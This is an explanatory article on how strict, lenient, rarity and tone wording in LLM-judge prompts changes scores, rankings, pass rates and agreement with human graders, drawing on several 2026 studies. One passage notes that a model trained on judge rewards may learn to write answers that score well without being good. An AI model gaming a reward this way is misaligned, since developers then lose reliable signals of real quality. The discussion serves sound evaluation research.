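Strictness instructions are also used to offset leniency. In a 2026 engineering post about AI agents that build software over long sessions, Anthropic says that language models tend to judge the output of language models generously, and that making a separate evaluator skeptical is much easier than making a model critical of its own work. The evaluator in that system finds things for the other model to improve, so an unfair criticism may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary revision, whereas in a benchmark it would lower a model's published score.

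*The AI Scientist* doesn't explain its rule about doubt, which was plausibly meant to offset leniency. It does explain a correction made outside the prompt. The researchers set Claude's threshold for accepting a paper at 8 out of 10, compared with 6 for the other models, because of its "persistent over-optimism bias". With the higher threshold, Claude accepted 20% of the papers that the conference had rejected, down from 95%, but it also rejected 61% of the papers that the conference had accepted.

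A third reason is to avoid overstating results. *UniClawBench* appears to be strict for this reason, since several of its caps apply to results that the agent can't back up. Song and colleagues make a related argument about the word "strict" in their baseline prompt for summaries. They concluded that a single judge agrees with people better than a pair of debating judges does, and they expected "strict" to work against that conclusion by making the baseline worse.

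Strictness is cautious only if high scores would support the researcher's claim. *MCP-Bench* concludes that even state-of-the-art models struggle with several of the skills it tests, and instructing the judge to expect most work to score 4 to 6 makes this conclusion easier to reach. The benchmark also uses automatic checks, which are better evidence for the conclusion because strictness instructions can't affect them.

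Developers who use a judge's scores as rewards in training have a further reason to ask for strictness, because a model may learn to write answers that score well without being good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore includes a rule that an answer "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" counts as very poor. *Reward Reasoning Model* doesn't explain why it asks for maximum strictness, but its purpose may be similar, since it also concerns rewards.

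Making a judge harsher on every answer would do little to discourage inflated rewards, because many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. Subtracting two points from rewards of 8, 7 and 6 gives 6, 5 and 4, but their differences from the average are still +1, 0 and −1. If a lenient judge gives all three answers the top score, however, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from them, so a strict judge that gives them different scores would be an improvement.

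Some strict wording may be copied from earlier work. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) repeats several of the strict lines in *MCP-Bench* almost word for word, including the rule about doubt, but attaches them to different score bands. Work with faults in 40% of its parts scores 5 to 7 under *MCP-Bench* and 4 to 6 under *MCPEvol-Bench*.

### The claim inside a rarity instruction

Telling a judge that top scores should be rare also tells it that excellent work is rare, before it has seen any of the work. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which tests AI-generated web pages, describes its fixed judging prompts as containing "reviewer-side scoring priors", meaning general standards for what counts as complete, broken or polished. An instruction that top scores should be rare adds a different kind of prior, about how often the work will meet the standard.

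Suppose an evaluator tells the judge that at most 10% of answers deserve the top score. The judge sees 100 answers together and recognizes excellent work perfectly. If 8 answers are excellent, all 8 get the top score and the limit does no harm. If 40 are excellent, only 10 can get it, and the judge has to score the other 30 too low even though it recognizes that they are excellent. The limit can also hide differences between models. If 40% of one model's answers are excellent and 10% of another's are, a judge that applies the limit to each model separately will give the top score to 10% of each model's answers.

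A judge usually scores one answer per call and has no record of its other scores, so it can't enforce a quota. It can only use the 10% figure as information about the answer it is scoring. Suppose an answer has qualities that are six times as common in excellent answers as in others. If 40% of all answers are excellent, the probability that this one is excellent is 80%. If 10% are, the probability is only 40%. The 10% figure is therefore a good reason to withhold the top score, but only if it is correct.

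Suppose that only good answers deserve the top score, and that a rarity instruction turns the neutral judge from the first example of cut-points into the stricter one. The share of good answers that get the top score then falls from 73% to 27%, and the share of middling answers that get it falls from 27% to 5%.

| Answers that deserve the top score | Judge | Deserving answers that miss it | Other answers that get it | Total errors |
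|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 100 | Neutral | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| 8 of 100 | Stricter | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 40 of 100 | Neutral | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| 40 of 100 | Stricter | 29 | 3 | 32 |

The instruction prevents 17 errors in the first batch, where excellent work really is rare, and adds 5 in the second. Discrimination is the same in all four rows. The stricter judge gives about 7 top scores in the first batch and 14 in the second, so it doesn't keep to the quota.

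Enforcing a quota requires some control over the whole set of scores. *RefSponse*, a 2004 system for astronomers to rate papers from 0 to 20, limited each user's average score. Its designers assumed that the number of papers deserving a score $S$ is proportional to $1/S^2$, which makes a paper worth 20 points 400 times rarer than a paper worth 1. Under this assumption, the average for scores from 1 to 20 is about 2.25, so each user's average (ignoring zeros) had to stay below that. A user who gave one paper a 20 had to give at least 15 others a 1. The designers hoped the limit would also make users reconsider their old scores.

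### Scores based on criteria or on rank

*RefSponse* and *MCP-Bench* both combine criterion-based and group-based scoring. A criterion-based score depends on whether the work meets a description. For example, the strict prompt in *Who's Keeping Score?* reserves high scores for responses that "clearly and thoughtfully meet the highest-level criteria", but any number of responses can earn them. A group-based score depends on how the work compares with other work, such as whether it is in the best tenth. The same essay could get the top score in a weak group and a middling one in a strong group.

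The two meanings can conflict within one prompt. The rubric in *MCP-Bench* gives a 9 or 10 for perfectly completing 90% to 100% of a task's requirements, and one of its examples gives a 9 for 19 out of 20. An agent that does this well on most tasks should usually get a 9 under the rubric, but the same prompt describes scores of 8 and above as exceptional. The judge can follow the rubric and ignore the claim about rarity, or it can find reasons to count fewer requirements as perfectly completed. The prompt makes the second option easy, because one redundant tool call makes that part of the work count as 0% perfect. If the judge lowered the score this way, the result would look as if it came from the criteria alone.

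Which meaning an evaluator needs depends on the decision. To decide whether an agent is good enough to use, or whether this year's model is better than last year's, the evaluator needs criteria that stay the same as the work improves. If top scores were limited to a fixed quota for each year's model, their share couldn't rise however much the models improved. To choose the best 10 answers out of 100, the evaluator needs only their order. A script can sort the judge's scores and keep the top 10, so the judge doesn't need a rarity instruction, but its scores should have few ties near the cutoff.

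## How much the instruction lowers scores, and what happens to rankings

In the fullest experiment so far, Song and colleagues gave the same work to neutral, strict and lenient judges and to pairs of judges that debated. The strict prompt lowered average essay scores by 0.61 points on a scale of 1 to 5, but the judges' rankings agreed with the human ones about as well as without it.

### Essays and news summaries

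The 600 Korean essays covered six topics, and two trained people had graded each essay. For the second task, seven systems had each summarized 100 news articles, and three people had rated each of the 700 summaries. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. These models are small or fairly old by late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest models.

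All prompts used the same rubric and scale. The figures below are averages over the six models. The mean scores for the lenient prompt are calculated from the score shifts in the paper.

| Judge | Essay mean | Essay RMSE | Essay Spearman | Summary mean | Summary RMSE | Summary Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.486 | | | 4.285 | | |
| Neutral | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
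| Strict | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges, debating | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, debating | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.813 | 0.409 |

The neutral judges already scored below the human graders on both tasks, so the strict prompt had no leniency to correct. It moved the scores further from the human ones, raising RMSE by about half for essays and by 30% for summaries. Spearman correlation fell by only 0.005 for essays and 0.011 for summaries.

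Song and colleagues tested these differences by repeatedly resampling the data. The change in score levels was far too large to be chance (p < 0.0001 on both tasks), but the change in rank agreement could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.54 for essays and 0.21 for summaries). This doesn't prove that the strict prompt had no effect on rankings. The test also held the six models fixed, so we can't infer from it how the prompt would affect another model.

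### Strict and lenient wording against the right baseline

Song and colleagues report that the strict prompt changed scores by −0.754 for essays and −0.613 for summaries, while the lenient prompt changed them by +0.086 and −0.057. They conclude that lenient wording has only about a tenth of the effect of strict wording. But these figures match the differences between the judge's scores and the human average, and the effect of the wording should be measured against the neutral judge's scores.

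| Prompt | Essays, against humans | Essays, against neutral | Summaries, against humans | Summaries, against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −0.754 | −0.612 | −0.613 | −0.263 |
| Lenient | +0.086 | +0.227 | −0.057 | +0.293 |

With a neutral prompt, the judge scored essays 0.14 points below the human graders and summaries 0.35 points below them. Measuring from the human average therefore overstates the strict prompt's effect by that gap and understates the lenient prompt's effect by the same amount. Measured from the neutral prompt's scores, lenient wording had more than a third as much effect as strict wording on essays, and slightly more effect than strict wording on summaries.

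The neutral summary prompt included the word "strict", which may have lowered the neutral scores. If it did, the table understates the strict prompt's effect and overstates the lenient prompt's. The essay prompt didn't have this problem, so the essay figures are probably more reliable.

Lenient wording also had a large effect in a study of exam grading. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade a 35-mark computer vision exam taken by 570 students at a Saudi university. Two people had graded every submission. The table shows how far each model's average was from the human average.

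| Model | Neutral | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.82 | −2.09 | +0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.65 | −4.25 | +1.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.45 | −6.81 | +1.00 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | −5.44 | +4.01 |

For all four models, the lenient prompt moved the average score further from the neutral prompt's average than the strict prompt did. On a second exam, in machine learning, this was true of three of the four. Here too the baseline wasn't quite neutral, because it told the model to be "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The lenient prompt therefore removed an instruction to be strict as well as adding one to be generous, which may explain why it changed the scores more.

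### How much of the extra error is a plain shift

RMSE can rise because a judge's scores are all too low by a similar amount, or because they are wrong by different amounts for different essays. The squared error separates the two:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{judge's mean} - \text{human mean})^2 + \text{variance of the differences}$$

The variance is what would remain if the evaluator added a constant to every score to make the two means equal. Applied to the averages from Song and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

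| Task | Judge | Squared error | Squared mean shift | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Essays | Strict | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Summaries | Neutral | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Summaries | Strict | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

For essays, the shift in the mean accounts for the entire increase in error. Adding 0.75 to every strict score would bring the RMSE down to about 0.62, and the same correction to the neutral scores would give 0.63, so the strict judge would be about as close to the human graders as the neutral one. For summaries, about a fifth of the increase remains after the correction, so the strict prompt also seems to have made the judges' errors vary somewhat more.

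This calculation is rough because it squares figures that are already averages over six models. Squaring each model's RMSE before averaging gives a rest of 0.41 for the neutral essay judges and 0.48 for the strict ones. But that method includes differences between the models' shifts in the rest, and the strict prompt made some models drop much further than others. Those differences can't be removed without each model's mean score.

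A judge can also have a small rest and still discriminate poorly. The lenient judges had the smallest rest on both tasks (about 0.33 and 0.24) but lower Spearman correlations than the neutral judges. This can happen when a judge gives similar scores to everything. A judge that gave every essay a 3.5 would never be very far from the human score, but it wouldn't rank the essays at all.

### Differences between the six judges

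The averages hide large differences between the models. Each cell below gives the neutral figure and then the strict one.

| Model | Essay RMSE | Essay Spearman | Summary RMSE | Summary Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 → 1.199 | 0.516 → 0.477 | 1.093 → 1.587 | 0.481 → 0.448 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 → 0.622 | 0.409 → 0.459 | 0.460 → 0.465 | 0.273 → 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 → 0.908 | 0.554 → 0.507 | 0.575 → 0.554 | 0.415 → 0.382 |
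| Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 → 0.584 | 0.532 → 0.517 | 0.414 → 0.609 | 0.540 → 0.505 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.640 → 1.055 | 0.477 → 0.493 | 0.750 → 0.936 | 0.449 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.938 → 1.472 | 0.534 → 0.542 | 0.799 → 1.153 | 0.590 → 0.568 |

RMSE rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini's scores were the closest to the human essay scores with the neutral prompt and the second furthest with the strict one. The strict prompt hardly affected Gemma 3 4B. An evaluator who measures the effect of a strict prompt on one model therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

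Spearman correlation rose in five comparisons and fell in seven, and never changed by more than 0.05. If strictness made judges look more carefully, correlation should have risen more often. Severity also had little to do with ranking, since under the strict prompt Qwen3.5-27B had the largest essay error of the six models but ranked the essays best.

### Whether the order itself changes

A strict prompt could change how the judge ranks the essays without changing its Spearman correlation with human graders, because the new order could gain as much agreement as it loses. Two rankings can each correlate at 0.5 with a third and still differ a lot from each other. To find out whether the order changed, a researcher has to compare the judge's scores with and without the strict prompt directly.

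Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared two judge prompts using Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 1,500 chatbot answers. The judge scored five qualities of each answer from 0 to 4. The first prompt already described the judge as a strict evaluator. The second described it as exacting and skeptical, reserved a 4 for flawless work, and told it to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

| Quality | Average change, in points | Scores that stayed the same | Correlation with the first scores |
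|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.61 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Correctness | −0.48 | 55.1% | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.37 | 62.9% | 0.79 |
| Complexity | −0.17 | 77.5% | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | +0.10 | 71.0% | 0.60 |

More than half of the helpfulness scores changed. Dividing the average change by the share that changed gives an average drop of about 1.1 points among those scores, as would happen if nearly all of them fell by one step. This is consistent with the judge applying a higher standard for each score.

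For verbosity, by contrast, about 19% of the scores went up and 10% went down if every change was a single step, so the stricter prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as shifting their scores. The instruction to penalize flaws may have been ambiguous for verbosity because length isn't clearly good or bad. The correlations for complexity and verbosity were also low when Li kept the first prompt and changed the judge to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these two qualities may be hard to score consistently with any prompt.

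The same prompt change lowered the overall score for summaries of Reddit posts by 23% of the scale's range, compared with 15% for the helpfulness score of chatbot answers. The correlation between the summaries' first and second overall scores was 0.84.

On a five-point scale, a correlation of 0.84 or 0.90 can occur without any reordering of the answers. If a judge moves its cut-points so that the weaker half of its 5s become 4s and the weaker half of its 4s become 3s, no answer overtakes another. In the worked example at the end of this section, the correlation between the scores before and after such a change is only 0.83.

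Averaging many calls gives finer scores and removes much of the random variation. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two open-weight OpenAI models scored candidate solutions to mathematical problems 64 times each, with three different prompts. The Spearman correlations between the prompts' rankings were all above 0.9. The prompts differed in their scales and grading rules, not only in strictness, but this is still good evidence that a judge's ranking can stay much the same despite large changes in how it scores.

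In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, the strict prompt raised Gemini Flash-Lite's average error from 3.34 to 5.75 marks, while its Spearman correlation with the human totals fell from 0.84 to 0.83. On the question where the model was already weakest, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.59. This larger drop is partly hidden in the correlation for total marks.

### When a strict prompt destroys the ranking

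The same exam prompt had a much worse effect on open-weight models. For 14 of the 17 that Habibullah and colleagues tested, the average error rose to at least 8 marks out of 35, about three times the average difference between two human graders. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave essentially every student zero, which left almost no ranking of students as well as lowering their scores.

Two sentences in the prompt caused most of the drop in scores. One told the grader to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work. The other forbade partial credit for code that doesn't run correctly, although the graders couldn't run code. In tests on three models, calling the grader harsh without either sentence moved the average error by less than two marks. Forbidding partial credit by itself made Llama and Mistral give everyone zero. Two other prompts asked for rigorous or exacting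 grading without these sentences, and each pushed only 2 of 13 models past the 8-mark limit.

Some of the zeros contradicted the judge's rationale. Both human graders gave one student full marks on the first question, 12 out of 12. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a rationale whose breakdown added up to 10 marks, then entered a score of 0. Similar contradictions appeared in 20% of that model's zeros on the question and in 43% of another Qwen model's. In these cases, the instruction changed the score even though the rationale gave the student credit.

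*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in a judge's general scoring level from a loss of resolution, where the judge stops giving different scores to different work. In its example, Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score after an update. Adding a constant to the scores can't restore the lost differences, so the spread of the scores is worth checking before adjusting their average.

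### Strict and lenient judges in debate

Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one might produce a balanced score. In Song and colleagues' version, both judges first scored the work independently. In each of four more rounds, they read each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

The two judges' final scores averaged 2.90 for essays and 3.83 for summaries, below the midpoints of their starting averages, which were 3.15 and 3.95. For essays, the final average was about 80% of the way from the lenient judge's starting average to the strict judge's. Because the two ended so close together, the lenient judge must have lowered its average by roughly 0.6 points, while the strict judge raised its average by about 0.1.

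Two neutral judges who debated ended only 0.10 points below a single neutral judge on essays, and slightly above one on summaries, so debating doesn't explain this. The strict judge's low numbers don't explain it either. When Song and colleagues removed the numbers from the messages and left only the reasons, the average fell further, to 2.77 for essays and 3.67 for summaries, which is about where the strict judge scored by itself.

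A more likely explanation is that the rules of the debate favoured criticism. Both essay judges could accept only points they could verify in the text, and a spelling mistake or an unsupported claim is easier to point to than good organization. The instructions were also uneven, since the strict essay judge "may" raise a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge must lower any high score it gave without evidence. With the more balanced summary prompts, the debate ended 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for essays. Swapping the two judges' revision rules would be a good test of this explanation, but the study didn't try it.

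The pattern also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini's average essay score fell from 3.08 to 2.45 during the debate, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 2.76 to 2.32. The smallest and largest Gemma models stayed at about 3.5 or a little above, close to the human average. When different models debated each other, the error depended on which one was strict. The essay RMSE was 1.14 with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, and 0.75 with the roles swapped. Gemma's scores had hardly changed under the strict prompt to begin with.

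Debate hurt the rankings more than strictness did. The strict prompt alone lowered the Spearman correlation for essays from 0.504 to 0.499, while the correlation fell to 0.451 after a debate between neutral judges and 0.424 after one between a strict and a lenient judge. Laddha and colleagues also found that debate made small models less accurate at right-or-wrong verdicts in every set-up they tried.

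### When one system loses more than the others

Evaluators often care more about which system is best than about individual answers. A strict prompt can change the ranking if it lowers some systems' scores more than others'.

Overton's undated test has an example of this. He took 400 texts and had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge four models' explanations of their labels on nine criteria. One of the four was GPT-OSS itself. These are some of the average scores out of 5, first with the original prompt and then with the harsh one:

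| Model | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency | All nine criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.89 → 4.50 | 4.61 → 4.36 | 4.53 → 4.39 |
| Phi-4 | 5.00 → 4.99 | 4.87 → 4.41 | 4.55 → 4.33 | 4.55 → 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS | 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.86 → 3.63 | 4.65 → 4.47 | 4.55 → 4.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.84 → 4.31 | 4.52 → 4.29 | 4.52 → 4.34 |

The harsh prompt did not reduce the ceiling effect on relevance, possibly because every explanation was relevant. Coherence changed the most. Before the harsh prompt, the four models were within 0.05 points of one another; with it, GPT-OSS dropped from third place to last, far behind the others.

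Coherence also changed the overall order. On the average of all nine criteria, GPT-OSS fell from second place to last under the harsh prompt. With coherence excluded, the harsh prompt lowered the scores but kept the models in the same order: Phi-4, GPT-OSS, Command A and Gemma 3.

The coherence result could reflect a real weakness in GPT-OSS's explanations. It could also be a quirk of how GPT-OSS grades its own writing, and Overton suggests that the model "overreacts" to the harsh prompt. He had no human scores for the explanations, so we can't tell which ranking is better. He also used only one judge.

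Overton emphasizes that the harsh prompt spread the scores out more. The extra spread came from some scores falling further than others. For each of the four models, his measure of the distance between the two score distributions (the Wasserstein distance) is almost exactly the drop in the average, and it would be larger if part of the distribution had moved up while the rest moved down. Without human scores, it isn't clear whether the larger drops were warranted.

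Large differences in severity don't always change the leaderboard. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for each judge's severity would reverse any rankings and found no more reversals than chance could explain.

### Pass rates

A strict prompt can greatly reduce the share of answers that pass even if their order stays the same. Suppose an answer needs at least a 4 to pass, and a strictness instruction moves half of a neutral judge's 5s down to 4 and half of its 4s down to 3. All the answers that originally scored 5 still pass, but half of those that scored 4 now fail.

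| | Neutral | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Answers with a 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Answers with a 3 | 15 | 35 |
| Answers with a 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean score | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 60% |

The mean falls by 0.4 points, or about 10%, while the pass rate falls by a quarter. The 20 answers that went from 5 to 4 still pass, so the drop in the pass rate comes entirely from the 20 that went from 4 to 3. If the pass mark had been 3, the pass rate would have stayed at 95%. The effect of a strict prompt on a pass rate therefore depends on how many answers were at or just above the pass mark.

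Lowering the pass mark afterwards doesn't undo the change. With a pass mark of 3, the strict judge passes 95% of the answers instead of the original 80%, because the 15 answers that already had a 3 now share that score with the 20 that used to have a 4, and the two groups can't be distinguished by score.

A uniform change in severity can also reverse the ranking of two systems by pass rate. Suppose system A gets a 4 on all 100 answers, and system B gets a 5 on 70 and a 2 on 30. The neutral judge passes 100% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Under the same instruction as before, half of A's answers drop to 3 and fail, but B's 5s are still at least 4. A's pass rate falls to 50% and B's stays at 70%. B has the higher mean under both the neutral prompt (4.1 compared with 4.0) and the strict one (3.75 compared with 3.5), so only the ranking by pass rate changes.

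Real leaderboards may be less sensitive than this invented one. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, counts a run as a pass if it scores at least 85%. Raising that mark has much the same effect as using a judge that lowers every score by the same amount. For pass marks between 75% and 90%, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.94 with the published one. At 95%, only 7.4% of runs passed, and the correlation fell to 0.87 because so few passes were left to separate the systems.

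The same problem arises when an evaluator changes something other than strictness, such as the rating format. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a seven-level format lowered one model's humour ratings by 7.6 percentage points but barely changed its rankings. Any fixed pass mark would therefore have produced a different pass rate.

If a company tracks its chatbot's average score or pass rate and switches to a stricter judge prompt, it could wrongly conclude that the chatbot has become worse. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers and regularly having the current judge score them. Because these answers never change, a consistent drop in their scores must come from the judge.

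## When stricter scores agree better or worse with human graders

A strictness instruction that lowers all of a judge's scores can bring them closer to those of one group of human graders and further from those of another, without making the judge any better at telling good work from bad. A rise in agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judge has improved, and how weak depends on how agreement is measured and who the graders were.

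### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares how often two graders give the same score with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items to which both graders give the same score. $P_e$ is the share that would match if each grader assigned their usual mix of scores at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

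Suppose people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge ranks the answers in the same order as the people and the correlation is 1, but none of the scores match, so $P_o$ is 0. Each grader uses each of its four scores a quarter of the time, and both use 2, 3 and 4, so $P_e$ is 3 × 1/16, or about 0.19. Kappa is therefore −0.23, which is worse than chance.

Plain kappa penalizes a one-point miss as much as a four-point miss. Weighted kappa penalizes near misses less. In this example, weighted kappa is 0.33 if the penalty is proportional to the distance between the scores, and 0.71 if it is proportional to the square of that distance.

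The intraclass correlation (ICC) is another common choice for numerical scores. Li and colleagues used a version called ICC(A,1) in their study of grading scales, where "A" stands for absolute agreement and "1" for the reliability of a single grader:

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{I - E}{I + (k-1)E + k(G - E)/n}$$

There are $n$ items and $k$ graders. $I$ measures how much the items' average scores differ, $G$ measures how much the graders' averages differ, and $E$ measures the remaining variation. In the example, $I$ is 3.33, $G$ is 2 and $E$ is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1), or 0.77. It is below 1 only because the judge scores one point lower than the human graders.

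Now suppose the judge gave scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under a strictness instruction, and the neutral judge gave 2, 3, 4 and 5. A second group of people, with a tougher standard, also graded the answers.

| Judge | Agreement with graders who gave 2, 3, 4, 5 | Agreement with graders who gave 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (2, 3, 4, 5) | κ = 1, ICC = 1 | κ = −0.23, ICC = 0.77 |
| Strict (1, 2, 3, 4) | κ = −0.23, ICC = 0.77 | κ = 1, ICC = 1 |

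The correlation is 1 in all four cells, but an evaluator with only the tougher graders would conclude that the instruction turned a useless judge into a perfect one, and an evaluator with only the more generous graders would conclude the opposite.

### Politeness and severity

Something similar seems to happen with real judges. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, tested whether a prompt's tone changes how well a judge agrees with people. Eight language models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. All 3,498 query–passage pairs already had human ratings from NIST, the US standards agency. The five cheaper models rated every pair twice, and the three flagship models rated a fixed 40% sample.

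Every prompt used the same rubric, but the text around it had five levels of politeness. The rudest level included the line "Don't waste my time with explanations", and the most deferential said the writer would be "incredibly grateful" for a rating. Each level had three phrasings so the researchers could separate the effect of tone from the effect of specific wording.

Zhang and Li suspected that tone affected agreement by changing the judge's severity. They define $\Delta$ as the judge's average score under the neutral prompt minus the human average, so it is positive for a lenient judge. $D$ is how far another tone moves the judge's average. The alignment change is

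$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$$

Agreement should rise if $A$ is negative, because the judge's average has moved closer to the human average, and fall if $A$ is positive.

If a lenient judge averages 0.5 points above the human graders and a rude prompt lowers its average by 0.3, $A$ is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and agreement should rise. If another judge starts only 0.05 points above the human graders, the same drop leaves it 0.25 points below them, so $A$ is 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.2, and agreement should fall. Even a lenient judge can overshoot. If the first judge's average fell by a full point, it would end up 0.5 points below the human average, and $A$ would be zero.

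Zhang and Li reported one judge separately because it always reasons before answering. The other seven were all lenient under the neutral prompt. Across these seven judges and the four other tones, the Spearman correlation between $A$ and the change in linearly weighted kappa was −0.80. Zhang and Li had predicted a negative correlation.

However, both quantities came from the same scores, so chance variation in those scores could have produced some of the correlation. To rule this out, Zhang and Li split the queries in half, calculated $A$ from one half and the change in kappa from the other, then swapped the halves. The combined correlation was −0.683 (p = 0.019).

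DeepSeek V4 Flash responded most clearly to tone. Under the neutral prompt, its scores averaged 0.54 points above the human ratings, and its kappa was 0.43. The rudest and the most deferential prompts each made it stricter and raised its kappa by about 0.05. Both prompts probably raised agreement by moving a lenient judge's scores closer to those of stricter human graders, since insults and flattery are unlikely to have each made the model better at recognizing relevant passages.

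For most of the other judges, neither extreme changed kappa by more than 0.013. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose kappa fell by 0.047 with the most deferential prompts. That fall came from only one of the three phrasings, which cut kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The correlation in the full data was still −0.68 without DeepSeek, so the pattern doesn't depend on that model alone, although many of the remaining changes were tiny.

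Tone had little effect on the quality of the search rankings. Zhang and Li measured quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. Average NDCG@10 changed by at most 0.011 for any judge and tone. The order of the passages changed somewhat. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was as low as 0.743 between the rankings from a neutral prompt and another tone. But τ, like a correlation, can fall when the cut-points between scores move, even if no passage overtakes another.

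The experiment varied tone, so it is only indirect evidence about instructions to be strict. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, which could have affected the scores separately. The evidence for the severity explanation is observational, as Zhang and Li acknowledge. They looked at whether agreement changed with each judge's severity, but didn't set severity directly. A change in discrimination could also have contributed, and $A$ can't detect one because it uses only average scores.

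### Matching one group of graders

The formula also fits the results of Song and colleagues, who gave judges explicit strict and lenient instructions. With neutral wording, the judges already scored below the human graders, so strict wording increased their error and lenient wording reduced it.

Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays provides another check, with five pairs of models in which one is a newer version or generation of the other. The table applies Zhang and Li's formula to these pairs. Offsets are the judge's average minus the human average, on a scale of 0 to 1000, and kappa is quadratically weighted.

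| Older and newer model | Offset | $A$ | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | −45 | .32 → .36 | .51 → .51 |
| Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | +133 | .36 → .25 | .51 → .53 |
| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | +20 | .36 → .35 | .55 → .56 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | −125 | .18 → .33 | .47 → .50 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | +30 → −40 | +10 | .38 → .38 | .50 → .53 |

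Kappa rose in the two pairs where the newer model was closer to the human average, and fell in the two where it was clearly further away. The Llama models differed in severity by about 70 points, but kappa was about the same because one was 30 points too lenient and the other 40 points too harsh. Correlation did not fall in any pair. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, but an evaluator who looked only at kappa would think it was a much worse grader.

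These are different models, so they may differ in skill as well as severity, and there are only five pairs. Still, the table shows how much severity can affect kappa, which fell by nearly a third from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

When a strictness instruction raises agreement with human graders, the judge may just have moved closer to the severity of the people who graded the reference set. The same move would have lowered agreement with more generous graders. How much this matters depends on how much human graders differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters for each set differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, so replacing one with the other would hardly affect a judge's apparent accuracy.

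Standards can differ more between groups, as they did between the Egyptian and Iraqi experts on the Arabic benchmark. A strictness instruction tuned to the Iraqi experts' stricter marks could make the judge too harsh on the Egyptian questions.

Matching a particular group's severity can be a good aim. A school that uses a judge alongside its own teachers needs a 4 from the judge to mean what a 4 from a teacher means. But a closer match doesn't prove that the judge now notices more flaws. If the evaluator can get scores from a second, more generous group, comparing the judge with both groups is a useful test. If the judge has become better at telling stronger work from weaker work, its ranking should agree more with each group's, whereas a change in severity alone will usually move its scores closer to one group's and further from the other's.

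### Skewed scores

Kappa also depends on how evenly the scores are spread. Suppose two graders each call 5 out of 100 answers unsafe, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90 answers, but two graders who each call 95% of answers safe would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. If each had called half the answers unsafe and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

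Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found this pattern in real verdicts. Six LLM judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o-mini's responses to two kinds of request. One kind asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other involved violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives the results in English for three of the questions. Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, similar to kappa, that works for more than two graders.

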